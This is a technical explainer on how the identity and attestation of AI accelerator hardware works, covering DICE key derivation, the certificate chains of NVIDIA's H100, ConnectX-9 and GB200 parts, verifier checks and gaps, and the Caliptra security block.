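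This gives the chip a permanent identity that doesn't depend on its firmware, and below it a set of keys that changes with every update. If the maker replaces F₁, the chip signs a certificate for the new key at its next start, and nobody has to contact the factory. A leak from layer 1 can then be repaired in the same way as a leak from layer 2, if verifiers reject the old hash.

When the factory certificate covers the DeviceID, a chip with an unapproved F₁ has no valid certificate chain, so a verifier can detect the problem by checking signatures alone. In Google's arrangement, DICE certifies whatever F₁ it finds, so a genuine chip running malicious firmware still presents a chain of valid signatures. A verifier that doesn't also check the firmware hashes will accept the chip.

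The fixed key also requires more hardware, because the ROM has to create key pairs and sign certificates as well as compute hashes. Google estimates that this takes about 8 kilobytes of ROM in addition to the basic cryptographic routines. A chip that has only standard DICE can imitate the arrangement by treating the first CDI as the UDS and running Google's steps in firmware. That firmware can never change without breaking the factory certificate.

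For the factory step, the profile offers three schemes. In the first, the factory injects the UDS, and the certificate is made in advance. In the second, the chip calculates the UDS at every start from two random values of at least 256 bits each, one created inside the chip and one injected by the factory. A leaked factory log would expose only one of the two values, as would a weakness in the chip's own noise circuit. The third scheme creates the UDS the same way but stores no certificate on the device. Instead, the maker keeps a hash of each chip's public key, and an online authority issues the certificate on request. The requester need not prove possession of the private key, since the certificate is useless without it.

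If the factory fails to provision a chip, the profile has it use an all-zero UDS, so anyone could calculate its keys. The first two schemes therefore include a test that an all-zero secret does not reproduce the chip's CDIs.

Linaro, a company that develops software for Arm processors, reports that Google has been moving to require the profile in Android.

### Separate secrets for stored data

A device can also use its secrets to encrypt, or seal, data so that only the same device in the same state can read it later. A key that changes with every firmware update is good for attestation, but data sealed with it would become unreadable after the first update.

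Google's profile therefore has DICE calculate two CDIs from the same UDS. It defines five inputs:

- *code*, a hash of the firmware;
- *configuration*, such as which debug ports are on and where the firmware was loaded from;
- *authority*, a hash representing the public keys that the chip accepts on signed firmware;
- *mode*, one byte that distinguishes normal operation, debugging, recovery and a chip that isn't fully set up;
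- *hidden*, an optional value that appears in no certificate, for instance an extra secret that changes when the device gets a new owner.

The formulas, with + for joining strings and KDF for the key-derivation function, are

CDI_Attest = KDF(UDS, H(code + configuration + authority + mode + hidden), "CDI_Attest")
CDI_Seal = KDF(UDS, H(authority + mode + hidden), "CDI_Seal")

The attestation secret changes if any input does. The sealing secret leaves out code and configuration, so it stays the same after an ordinary update signed under the same authority. It does change with the mode, so a chip in debug mode can't decrypt what it sealed in normal operation. Later layers repeat both calculations, using the previous layer's two secrets in place of the UDS.

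A sealing secret that stays the same across firmware updates lacks the protection in the worked example. If buggy firmware leaks the secret, the patched version calculates the same one, and the attacker can still read the data. Other signed versions calculate it too, so an attacker who reinstalls an old, vulnerable release can unseal what the new release stored. Google warns that sealing works well only with verified boot, in which a chip refuses firmware without an approved signature, but a signature check alone doesn't stop this attack because the old release also has an approved signature.

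For this case the profile describes versioned sealing keys. They need extra hardware that takes a version number and produces a key, but only for versions up to the one now running. Release 7 can calculate the keys for releases 1 to 7, but release 6 can't calculate the key for release 7. After each upgrade the device re-encrypts its data under the newest key, so older releases can't read it.

### The ConnectX-9's six certificates

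The ConnectX-9 is a network adapter, a card that connects a server to the data-centre network. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the adapter's six-level certificate chain.

| Certificate | When it comes into being | Where the device keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | Before manufacture of the individual device | In the device's firmware image |
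| L4 | At manufacture | In write-protected memory |
| L5 | At each boot | In volatile internal memory |
| L6 | At each boot | In volatile internal memory |

L1 to L3 probably have the same roles as the three authorities in NVIDIA's chain for switch trays. L4 is the first certificate that NVIDIA provisions to the individual device.

The adapter's hardware root of trust and its privileged start-up code create L5 and L6. L5 includes a SHA2-384 hash of the hardware configuration and the first mutable firmware code. L6 includes a SHA2-384 hash of the runtime firmware, which operates the adapter after start-up. When a verifier asks, the device returns the whole chain and uses L6's private key to sign its measurements. The exchange follows SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a set of standard messages for requesting certificates and measurements from a device.

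NVIDIA doesn't publish the formulas behind these keys. The layout suggests an arrangement like Google's, with a fixed device key above the firmware keys. L4 is in write-protected memory, which would be an awkward place for a certificate that had to change with firmware, and the hash of the first mutable code doesn't appear until L5. If the adapter follows the DICE rule, a runtime firmware update changes only L6, and an update to the first mutable code changes L5 and L6 while L4 remains valid.

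The verifier gets each of the two hashes twice. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the adapter's signed measurements, and entries 15 and 16 should equal the hashes in L5 and L6. The copies in L5 and L6 are better evidence. Runtime firmware replaced by an attacker might be able to put a false hash in the measurements if it can use L6's private key, but it could not have altered L6, which earlier code signed before the runtime firmware started. A mismatch between the copies would be a clear sign of a problem. NVIDIA's reference file contains both hashes, so a verifier can also compare them with approved values.

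Two other entries cover weaknesses that the hashes can miss. One shows whether anybody has applied a debug token, which unlocks support or debugging functions, since the last reset. Its value in the reference file is all zeros. The other gives the minimum security version for three pieces of firmware, which indicates how far back someone could downgrade the device. The reference file omits this entry, and each operator has to set its own threshold.

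NVIDIA's older ConnectX-7 has seven certificates and creates three of them at each boot, according to NVIDIA. The BlueField-3, an older network card with its own general-purpose processor, has six, like the ConnectX-9. The ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 follow an early Trusted Computing Group draft and put their firmware hashes in a certificate field that the group's registry now reserves for a different data structure. The 2026 architecture draft provides an alternative field for makers that have already used the original field this way, and the ConnectX-9 uses the alternative. A verifier that handles all three products has to recognise the older two and read the original field differently for them.

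## How a verifier checks an NVIDIA H100

NVIDIA has published the layout of the ConnectX-9's certificates almost field by field, but much less about the H100. An account of one complete H100 attestation therefore has to combine NVIDIA's white papers with forum answers, driver code and outside research. The most detailed research is a 2026 MLSys conference paper by Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University. On a server with eight H100s, they intercepted calls in NVIDIA's driver and verification software and extracted the certificates and signed reports.

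Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the rest of the server can read and alter traffic between the customer's confidential virtual machine and the GPU, install different firmware on the GPU, or physically remove the GPU. All evidence about the GPU therefore reaches the virtual machine through a channel the attacker controls.

### Starting the GPU and opening a session

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the H100's Foundation Security Processor starts from read-only memory as soon as the card has power. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, sends this processor the location of the next firmware, GSP-FMC, with a hash, a public key and a signature. The processor checks the signature before it starts GSP-FMC, which then checks and starts GSP-RM, the main firmware that manages the GPU. Because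 the public key arrives along with the firmware, the processor also needs a fixed record of which keys are NVIDIA's, or anyone could sign their own firmware and send the matching key.

The driver and the GPU then use SPDM messages to set up an encrypted session. It begins with a Diffie–Hellman key exchange. The driver picks a random number *a* and sends the point *a*·*G*, and the GPU picks *b* and sends *b*·*G*. Each side multiplies the point it received by its own number, so both arrive at

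*a*·(*b*·*G*) = *b*·(*a*·*G*)

The two sides derive their session keys from this result, which an eavesdropper who saw both points can't feasibly calculate. Gu and colleagues list 44 session keys, 32 of which protect the engines that copy data into and out of the GPU.

The key exchange alone doesn't stop the host from running one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU, then decrypting and re-encrypting everything that passes between them. SPDM therefore has the GPU sign the messages of the exchange with a certified key. The host can't produce that signature, so the driver can detect the interference if it checks the signature against the right certificates.

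Nertney adds that a GPU in confidential mode won't start a second session until someone resets it, and a reset wipes its memory. The host therefore can't wait until the customer has checked the GPU and then open its own session to read the customer's data.

### The nonce and the signed report

NVIDIA's Attestation SDK, a software library, generates the nonce and passes it to the GPU through the driver. The SPDM messages follow a fixed sequence. NVIDIA (2025) lists the messages that its network devices support. Three of them establish the protocol version, the device's capabilities and the algorithms, GET_CERTIFICATE fetches the certificates, and GET_MEASUREMENTS fetches the signed measurements. With the H100, the driver handles the SPDM messages, and the customer's software receives the certificates and the finished report.

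The SPDM signature covers both the request, which contains the nonce, and the response. Attaching an old response to a new nonce therefore invalidates the signature.

It isn't clear which part of the GPU signs with the attestation key. Gu and colleagues couldn't tell whether it is the SEC2 engine or the Foundation Security Processor. In a developer-forum thread about the GPU's security processors, an NVIDIA engineer said that the GPU System Processor (GSP) does it, with one software partition handling SPDM messages and another signing them. A verifier receives the same signature in all three cases, but the answer matters for judging how exposed the attestation key is, because the GSP also runs GSP-RM, a large program that constantly exchanges commands with the driver.

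### Five certificates

The verifier needs a certificate chain to check the signature. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's chain has five certificates, which the verifier gets from two places.

| Certificate | Key it certifies | Signed with | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The key that signs reports | The chip's device identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | The key in this chip's fuses | The provisioner key | GPU |
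| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual chips | The model key | Driver |
| Model | The authority for the GPU model | The root key | Driver |
| Root | NVIDIA's top authority | Itself | Driver, then replaced |

The top three certificates seem to have the same roles as the root, product and factory authorities in NVIDIA's chain for switch trays. Many chips share these certificates, so NVIDIA can ship them with the driver instead of storing them on every GPU.

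The sources disagree about where the device identity certificate comes from. Gu and colleagues write that the GPU supplies it. In *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) say that the driver builds it from a public key stored in the card's EEPROM, a small rewritable memory. The driver can't create the provisioner's signature, so that signature must also be stored somewhere, and another of their slides shows a device certificate in the EEPROM. The difference doesn't affect security, because a driver that put a different key into the certificate would invalidate its signature.

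The verifier checks each signature in the chain and asks NVIDIA's online service whether any of the certificates have been revoked. If these checks pass, the verifier requests the report and checks it with the public key in the attestation certificate.

### Why the verifier uses its own copy of the root

Before checking the certificate chain, the verifier replaces the root certificate that the driver supplied with its own copy. Gu and colleagues explain that this prevents a compromised driver from undermining the chain.

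A verifier needs its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate. If it trusted the root it received from the driver, an attacker who controlled the driver could supply a forged root with four forged certificates below it and pass off a program on a laptop as an H100. A verifier with its own copy checks the forged model certificate against NVIDIA's real root key, and the check fails.

The driver can safely supply the provisioner and model certificates because the verifier can trace their signatures back to a root it already holds. A malicious driver could withhold them or send the wrong ones, but that would only make the check fail.

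The customer can rely on the verifier's root certificate only if their copy of the verifier is genuine. A cloud company that supplied the virtual machine's software could include a different root certificate or a verifier that always reports success. The customer can detect this through the CPU's attestation, which covers what the virtual machine loaded when it started.

### How the chip makes its attestation key

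Four of the five certificates exist before the chip starts. The chip itself makes the fifth, which is for the attestation key. Nertney writes that this key is "generated deterministically at each full chip reset" and that the device identity key signs its certificate. Gu and colleagues write that the GPU calculates the key from its fused secret and measurements of specific firmware.

These two accounts are consistent. A deterministic calculation gives the same key whenever its inputs are the same, and Gu and colleagues identify the inputs. If both accounts are right, an H100 gets the same attestation key after every reset and a new one only when someone changes the measured firmware. The same key may therefore sign reports for months, so a verifier can tell that a report is recent only by checking its nonce.

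In outline, this is what DICE does. Two details of the H100's design also suggest DICE. Gu and colleagues expand the FMC in GSP-FMC as "First Mutable Code", the older DICE term for the first firmware that the chip measures, though the Linux kernel documentation expands it as "Falcon Microcontroller". NVIDIA's attestation result also includes a check that the certificate's FWID matches the report. FWID, short for firmware identifier, is the DICE name for the firmware hash that a chip writes into a certificate. The H100 has a fixed device key above a key that changes with the firmware, which resembles Google's profile more than the original form of DICE, in which the maker certifies a key derived from the first firmware.

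The H100 has fewer layers than textbook DICE. It starts at least two pieces of firmware, GSP-FMC and GSP-RM, but creates only one certificate, while the ConnectX-9 creates two. A verifier has to rely on the measurements in the attestation report for any firmware that the certificate's hash doesn't cover.

NVIDIA has left the most important details undocumented:

- It doesn't specify which firmware goes into the key. If only GSP-FMC does, an update to GSP-RM leaves the attestation key unchanged, and a key that leaked through a bug in GSP-RM would still work after the patch.
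- It doesn't specify whether the fused secret in the calculation is the device identity key itself or a separate value, like the unique device secret in DICE.
- It gives no formula, and doesn't explain whether the hardware blocks access to the secret before GSP-FMC runs, as DICE requires.

NVIDIA states that the external root-of-trust chips in its systems have certificate chains that "comply with TCG DICE standards" (TCG is the Trusted Computing Group). Nertney's description of the H100's attestation key doesn't mention DICE. When asked about signing on the forum, NVIDIA's engineer linked to a video on how the chip derives the key. Gu and colleagues couldn't observe the calculation inside the GPU, so their description is best read as an informed reconstruction.

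An H100's owner could test some of this without NVIDIA's help by recording the public key in the attestation certificate, resetting the GPU, and then updating one piece of firmware at a time to see which updates change the key. The test couldn't show how well the chip protects the secret.

### The 64 measurement records

The signature covers the report's two main parts. The first is a set of 64 measurement records, each containing a code for the type of measurement, a size, and the hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. The second is a block of plain data that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card.

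Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud give examples of what the GPU measures:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fuses | Whether debugging is possible, which old firmware the chip refuses |
| VBIOS | Signatures of the firmware it contains, tables used to start the device |
| Firmware that the driver loads | Signatures of the code for engines such as the security processors |
| Start-up settings | Firewalls on the connection to the processor, state of the debug interfaces |
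| Runtime settings | Production or development policy, isolation between users |

Some of these values are fixed once the GPU has started, but others can change later, so the customer may request a new report at any time. The report also shows which of three modes the GPU is in: confidential computing off, on, or a developer mode that turns on performance counters, which could leak information about a workload. The cloud company chooses the mode, and the customer uses the report to confirm it.

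In the forum thread on the GPU's security processors, the engineer describes the storage for measurements as a hardware subsystem of registers that firmware can extend. In the usual form of this technique, a register that holds *M* and receives a new value *x* changes to

*M*′ = H(*M* ‖ *x*)

No instruction sets the register directly. After start-up code records *x*₁, malicious firmware that runs later can add further values, but to make the register show the approved value it would have to find an input with a particular hash, which is infeasible. The register therefore still reflects *x*₁ until the next reset.

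This protects what the GPU has already recorded, but a GPU has far too many registers and too much memory to record everything.

### Reference files for the driver and the VBIOS

To check the 64 hashes, a customer needs a list of the correct ones. NVIDIA publishes this list in files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs). Each H100 check needs two RIMs, one for the driver release and one for the VBIOS release, because the driver and VBIOS can change independently.

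IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a wiki page, describes a public service where anyone can download the files. The service lists them by name, such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 for one driver release (GH100 is the chip in the H100). The verifier takes the version numbers from the signed report, requests the two matching files, and checks them much as it checked the GPU. Each file comes with its own certificate chain, to which the verifier again adds its own copy of the root. It then checks the file's signature and confirms that the file's version matches the GPU's.

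The verifier also checks that the two files don't both supply an active value for the same record, since it would be unclear which one to use. It then compares each measurement in the report with the one or more values allowed for that record.

The verifier can pass software with known security holes, because it chooses its reference files based on the versions listed in the report. If the cloud company installs an old, vulnerable VBIOS, the report lists the old version, the verifier fetches the reference file for that version, and every hash matches. NVIDIA includes both version numbers in the verification result as text, so a customer can reject anything older than a chosen release. The fuses that block old firmware help only if NVIDIA has already barred that release.

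The "driver" reference file also has a misleading name. A developer compiled and loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver and found that the check still passed. A reply in the forum thread that followed, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, along with the VBIOS and the fuses. The kernel driver runs on the main processor, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check it directly.

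A malicious driver could therefore work with a genuine H100, pass every check, and then give the session keys to the cloud company. The verifier's own copy of the root certificate doesn't prevent this, because every certificate in the chain is genuine. The developer concluded that the processor's attestation has to cover the driver, and that seems right. A customer can trust the GPU on the basis of a valid H100 report only if the virtual machine at the other end of the session has passed its own check.

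### Checking locally or through NVIDIA's service

The customer can run the comparison in the virtual machine or send the evidence to NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the local verifier collects the evidence and compares the values itself, but gets the reference files and certificate status from NVIDIA's online services. A local check therefore normally needs a network connection, though Nertney mentions an option for sites with no outside connection.

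The alternative is the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues from Intel and NVIDIA, the service accepts a GPU's report, fetches the reference values, checks certificates and signatures, compares the measurements, and returns a signed token with the results. NVIDIA signs the token with a short-lived key whose certificate lasts 24 hours, according to Nertney, and the customer's software checks the signature with a public key that NVIDIA publishes. The customer, or a program acting for the customer, then decides whether to use the GPU.

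The service has its own rule against replayed evidence. When it receives a report, it stores the nonce and a hash of the device certificate's public key for 24 hours. During that time, it rejects any other report from the same device with the same nonce. Honest customers should never trigger this rule, because two nonces with at least 128 random bits almost never match by chance.

However, the pair exists only in the memory of the service instance that handled the request, so another instance would accept the same evidence. The same instance would also accept it after 24 hours or, presumably, after a restart. If somebody saves a valid report on Monday and submits it again on Wednesday with its original nonce, the nonce still matches the report and the signature is still genuine. The service can then return a new token with a positive result, although the GPU may no longer be in the server.

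The customer can close these gaps by comparing the nonce in the token with the one chosen for this check. If Wednesday's token contained Monday's nonce, the mismatch would reveal the replay. This works only if the party relying on the result chose the nonce. If a company lets a remote virtual machine choose its own nonce and forward the token, whoever controls that machine can send an old token. The service's 24-hour memory is at most a backup.

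With the local verifier, a customer doesn't have to trust NVIDIA's servers to carry out the comparison correctly and report it honestly. But the root certificate, the reference values and the revocation answers still come from NVIDIA, and no local calculation can show whether NVIDIA was right to approve the firmware on its list. The local verifier also runs inside the environment it helps to assess. A remote service avoids that problem and is easier to keep current across many machines.

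A complete check can involve more than one company. Intel describes two independent verifiers for a machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, its own Trust Authority service and NVIDIA's remote service. The GPU's driver runs in the part of the machine that the processor protects, so a customer needs both the processor and the GPU to pass verification.

### The verdict

NVIDIA's software returns an overall result of true or false, along with the individual findings behind it. Version 3.0 of the format has about 30 items for each GPU. The list below gives the main ones and the problems they can reveal.

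| Finding | What a failure could mean |
|---|---|
| The nonce in the report matches | Somebody replayed an old report |
| The certificates are valid | A forged chain, or an expired or revoked certificate |
| The firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report | The attestation key belongs to different firmware from the firmware reported |
| The report's signature is valid | Somebody altered the report or lacks the private key |
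| The verifier could fetch the reference files, and their signatures and versions are right | A network fault, a missing file or a tampered file |
| The measurements match | The GPU isn't in a state that NVIDIA lists for those versions |

The result also shows whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is possible. The second version of the format combined the firmware-identifier check with the checks on the certificate chain, so a customer couldn't tell which check had caused a failure.

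After a positive result, the GPU still doesn't accept programs until the user puts it into a "ready" state, according to Gu and colleagues. The remote service can apply a policy that excuses known mismatches, and the customer can apply its own policy to the token, so two customers can reach different decisions from the same evidence.

### A repaired chip that failed the check

A mismatch can have causes other than an attack. The H100's main memory is HBM3, a fast memory in the same package as the processor. The GPU reaches it through several channels, which sometimes fail. NVIDIA has introduced a repair for certain GPUs of the H100's generation. If diagnostics find a faulty channel before a GPU is returned to the manufacturer, they burn fuses that permanently disable it. The GPU then resumes normal work, so the owner doesn't have to return it.

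The repair changes measurements that the verifier compares with its reference values. Drivers before release 550.127.05 don't accept the new values, so a repaired GPU fails attestation with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA names five affected releases, from 550.54.14 to 550.113, although the advisory's title omits the last one and ends the range at 550.90.12. Gu and colleagues used one of the five, 550.54.15, in their experiments.

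NVIDIA's remedy is to upgrade the driver. This probably works because a newer driver release comes with a newer reference file, which can list the repaired configurations as allowed. The advisory doesn't explain the mechanism.

A repaired GPU still has its device identity key. Errors of this kind come from comparing measurements of the chip's state, which is separate from checking the certificates and signature, so an inspector could still tell which chip had answered. But a customer about to send private data would have reason to stop, because an unexpected fuse setting could also mean that somebody had enabled debugging.

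NVIDIA suggests that customers who can't upgrade at once show the advisory to their security teams, to confirm that the failures come from a known hardware change and not a breach. The advisory can't confirm that for a particular machine, because an attacker who had altered the GPU's settings could also produce a mismatch, and would benefit if the security team had grown used to excusing them. The first version of the remote service's result format listed the mismatched records with their measured and expected values, but version 3.0 reports only success or failure for the measurements as a whole, and the advisory doesn't specify which records a repair changes. Upgrading the driver and attesting again is a better test. The GPU should then pass if the repair was the only cause, so the customer has to look for another explanation if it still fails.

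## Identity in newer NVIDIA systems and in other makers' accelerators

A customer who attests one H100 checks a single chip, but NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs that works as one machine. Its nine switch trays hold the NVSwitch chips that link the GPUs. Each tray contains six parts that sign attestation evidence, so the rack has 54 keys in its switch trays and 72 in its GPUs, not counting network adapters.

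### Who signs for what

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists the six signers in a GB200 switch tray. Five are external roots of trust (eRoTs), small security chips that each sit beside another component and measure the flash memory holding its firmware. They cover the tray's management controller (a small computer for remote administration), a programmable logic chip, the tray processor's start-up firmware, and the two NVSwitch chips. The sixth signer is the tray's TPM, which covers the operating system's boot loaders and some start-up settings.

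The table adds the H100 and two parts that NVIDIA documents for newer systems.

| Part | What it signs for | Signature algorithm | Certificate chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 GPU | Its own firmware and settings | ECDSA P-384 | NVIDIA root, then authorities for the GPU model and for provisioning |
| eRoT chip | Firmware in a neighbouring component's flash | ECDSA P-384 | NVIDIA root, with DICE certificates below it |
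| TPM in a GB200 switch tray | Boot loaders and start-up settings | ECDSA P-384 | NVIDIA root, then authorities for TPMs and for the factory |
| NVLink 6 switch chip | Its own firmware and settings | Not specified | Six levels, judging by its certificate numbers |
| ConnectX-9 network adapter | Its own firmware and settings | Not specified | Six levels under NVIDIA |

For the last two parts, NVIDIA's measurement and certificate pages give the hash functions but no signature algorithm.

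The NVLink 6 switch chip belongs to the Vera Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, and its entry marks a change from the GB200. There, the NVSwitch eRoT signs a statement about the firmware stored in flash, so its report would look the same if someone replaced the switch chip and left the flash alone. The Open Compute Project also warns that an attacker with reasonable skill can bypass a separate security chip's checks by inserting a device into the wires to the flash. A root of trust inside the chip it protects is much harder to bypass.

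The NVLink 6 chip provides its own attestation measurements. NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* describes signed entries for the chip's security controller firmware, hardware configuration and any debug tokens. Two more entries repeat the firmware hashes in the chip's fifth and sixth certificates, as on the ConnectX-9. Another entry, for debug-token settings, has a field for part of the chip's unique identifier.

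Some products use both a security controller inside the main chip and an external root of trust (eRoT). NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* describes a BlueField network card with two attestation targets. The security controller covers the card's processor and networking firmware, and the eRoT covers its management controller.

### Whether anything ties the keys together

If all 126 parts give valid answers, the verifier knows that each part is genuine and which part it is, but not that they are all in the same rack.

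In a GB200 switch tray, the management controller collects the eRoT reports over internal wiring and passes them to the outside verifier. Each report is signed separately, and NVIDIA describes no signature covering the whole set. The TPM's response goes through network ports attached to the tray's processor instead. Sending the same nonce to all six parts shows that they all responded recently, but not that they are in the same tray. The nonce is optional in the command that generates a report. If the user omits it, the management controller picks one, and the user must trust the controller that the report is fresh.

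Other parts of the rack have stronger links. The signed key exchange ties a GPU to its session with a confidential virtual machine, and attestation services can check several parts at once. According to Intel (2026), its Trust Authority can now attest a confidential virtual machine and NVIDIA's H100 or B200 GPUs in one workflow. The customer gets one verdict, but the strength of the link between the processor and the GPU still depends on the session.

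Customers can load their own certificate chains into the ConnectX-9 slots that NVIDIA's chain doesn't use, according to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates*. A data centre could issue each adapter a certificate naming its server and rack position. The eRoTs don't allow certificates from anyone but NVIDIA, according to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026).

Vera Rubin switch trays have separate platform identity certificates, with their own root, one authority below it and four issuing authorities below that. Judging by their names, these certificates identify trays, while those in the table identify chips.

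How much this adds depends on what the certificates contain, but NVIDIA publishes only the authorities' names, fingerprints and download links. The certificates could certify one key for the tray, probably held in a security chip on its main board. A verifier could recognise the tray over time, but a technician could swap a switch chip without affecting the certificate. Or they could list the tray's components with their serial numbers, as the Trusted Computing Group's platform certificate format allows. A verifier could then compare the list with the parts that respond and notice a swap. Anyone with a Vera Rubin tray could find out which design NVIDIA uses by reading the tray's certificate. In either case, the hierarchy covers only switch trays, and NVIDIA lists nothing under this root for compute trays or whole racks.

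### From Hopper to Blackwell and Rubin

Customers verify a single Blackwell GPU in the same way as one from Hopper, the NVIDIA generation that includes the H100. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process as identical, with the same software, verification steps and result fields. The identity key is still stored in fuses, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur.

A virtual machine can use eight Hopper GPUs together, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts it, though the white paper doesn't explain how the GPUs authenticate one another. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, a ninth of the GPUs in an NVL72 rack.

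Blackwell also supports a faster connection to the processor. On Hopper, software encrypts each transfer and leaves it in an unprotected area of memory, called a bounce buffer, for the other side to collect. Blackwell can encrypt the connection in hardware, under a standard called TDISP that lets a virtual machine admit a device into its protected memory. The processor must support TDISP too, and any switch on the path must be able to pass the encrypted traffic. TDISP makes the identity check more important, because a fake GPU that a virtual machine had admitted could read protected memory directly, while one that reaches only the bounce buffer can read only encrypted data.

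The August 2025 white paper describes TDISP as an available option in some places and as a future one in another. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, still found bounce buffers in use on a server with eight B200s. Their company, Confidential.ai, has a commercial interest in the technology. They compared runs on the same machine with the protections on and off. Well-configured AI models lost about 1–3% of their speed when answering requests, and training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%, mostly because of the encrypted traffic between GPUs. With stock software, the loss was 30–40%. They didn't measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protections hold.

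Less has been published about Rubin GPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA designed the Vera Rubin NVL72 for confidential computing across the whole rack, with encrypted interconnects and hardware attestation. This design would remove the eight-GPU limit. The article doesn't describe the Rubin GPU's certificates, and NVIDIA's attestation guide for its network devices and switch trays covers the parts around the GPU.

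### Caliptra: a shared design for chip identity

Caliptra is a complete security block with its own small processor, read-only code and cryptographic circuits. Anyone can read its hardware design and firmware, whereas outsiders can't inspect how NVIDIA's GPUs derive their keys. The Open Compute Project publishes the Caliptra specification, and AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contributed to the current version under its licence. The block takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre of a modern chip and creates its chain of keys in under 200 milliseconds at start-up.

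Each chip's fuses hold an encrypted 512-bit seed. At a cold start, the hardware decrypts the seed with a key built into its logic, derives the first secrets and immediately clears the decrypted value. It then builds the following key ladder, using the DICE method of mixing a hash into each secret.

| Key | What goes into it | What certifies it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial device identity (IDevID) | The fused seed | The chip maker's provisioning authority | Never |
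| Local device identity (LDevID) | The above, plus random bits that the owner can burn in | IDevID | When the owner burns new bits |
| First firmware key | The above, plus the first firmware's hash, the debug state and the owner's firmware-signing key | LDevID | When any of these inputs changes |
| Runtime firmware key | The above, plus the runtime firmware's hash | First firmware key | As above, and with each runtime update |

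The runtime firmware can also create keys for other parts of the chip. For example, an accelerator's main controller could have Caliptra sign its responses to SPDM requests.

The local device identity (LDevID) exists because the initial one (IDevID) can't be replaced. If someone at the factory copies the seeds of accelerators sold to a cloud company, that person can calculate every chip's IDevID key and impersonate the chips. When the accelerators arrive, the company can have each one burn new random bits into its fuses and restart. Each chip then has an LDevID that depends on bits the thief never saw. The company records the new public keys and from then on rejects any others.

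A thief who has stolen the IDevID key can attack the first registration by making a false LDevID and signing a valid certificate for it, so the signature alone doesn't prove that the owner has the right LDevID. The Open Compute Project therefore requires an enrolment procedure that a remote attacker can't interfere with, which could mean connecting a cable directly to the chip in a controlled room. No online service reports revoked LDevIDs, so the owner has to keep a list of the ones it accepts.

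The supply of random bits is only 32 bytes, which the specification describes as four 8-byte slots in one passage and two 16-byte slots in another. The first owner may use all of it, so a second-hand buyer can't count on renewing the identity.

Both the maker and the owner of a chip must sign its Caliptra firmware, and the chip's certificates include a hash of the owner's public key. A verifier can therefore see whose key authorised the firmware, which is some evidence of who controls the chip. If the chip's fuses also hold that hash, Caliptra won't start firmware that lacks the owner's signature, so someone who stole the chip without the owner's signing key couldn't put different Caliptra firmware on it. The old firmware would still run, however, and the certificates would still contain the hash of the old owner's key.

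In the mode carried over from the first version, Caliptra signs measurements that the rest of the chip gives it, so if the chip's start-up code supplies a false hash, Caliptra signs it. Version 2.0 adds a mode in which Caliptra itself authorises the firmware for the rest of the chip, which reduces reliance on the start-up code.

NCC Group (2023), a security consultancy, assessed Caliptra's code for Microsoft and reported findings, including some in the read-only code. But a reader of the published design still can't tell whether a particular chip matches it. The specification also leaves out the physical layout, the tests after manufacture and the security of the factory.

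### AMD, Google, Amazon and Intel

The Open Compute Project lists data-centre GPUs and other accelerators among the devices Caliptra is meant for, though processors have the highest priority. The project says Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in chips they design for their own clouds, and AMD has committed to using it in server products.

The specification doesn't name any accelerators. It describes AMD as one of the two main suppliers of server processors, so the commitment may cover AMD's processors but not its Instinct accelerators. "Cloud silicon" could include Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) or Microsoft's Maia accelerator, but it could equally mean processors or network chips. Amazon, which makes the Trainium accelerator, and Intel, which makes Gaudi, aren't among the committed adopters, though their chips could still have identity keys of some other design.

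Intel's documentation for its Trust Authority explains GPU attestation in detail, but the GPUs are NVIDIA's, so it isn't evidence about Intel's own Gaudi accelerators.

A maker's commitment to Caliptra doesn't by itself let a customer verify an Instinct, TPU, Trainium or Gaudi chip. The customer would also need the maker's root certificate, the format of the signed report, a list of approved measurements and a way to learn about revoked certificates. NVIDIA provides all of these for the H100, although it doesn't publish how it derives the keys.

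The signature would also give some customers less assurance. Google and Amazon run many of their accelerators in their own data centres, so a customer who rents one may want protection from the same company that certifies the chip. That company's certificate could still expose a rogue technician who had no access to the certificate authority, but it couldn't protect against the company itself. Caliptra partly addresses this by making the design public, although the company still issues the certificates.

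### When the signature algorithm is built into the chip

A chip's read-only code and fuses, which its maker can't patch, also tie it to a signature algorithm. The first code the chip runs must check a signature before it loads anything else, and the factory certificate covers a key of one particular type. If that algorithm is broken, the chip may have no trustworthy way to move to another. Caliptra's template for the IDevID certificate sets an expiry date of 31 December 9999, so expiry won't force a change.

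ECDSA is likely to fail at some point, because a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key *d* from the public key *Q*. The attacker wouldn't need access to the chip, since *Q* is in its certificate. Breaking the maker's root key once would let the attacker certify any number of fake chips. All six signers in the GB200 switch tray use ECDSA P-384, and NVIDIA lists no alternative, so none of them could be trusted after such an attack became possible.

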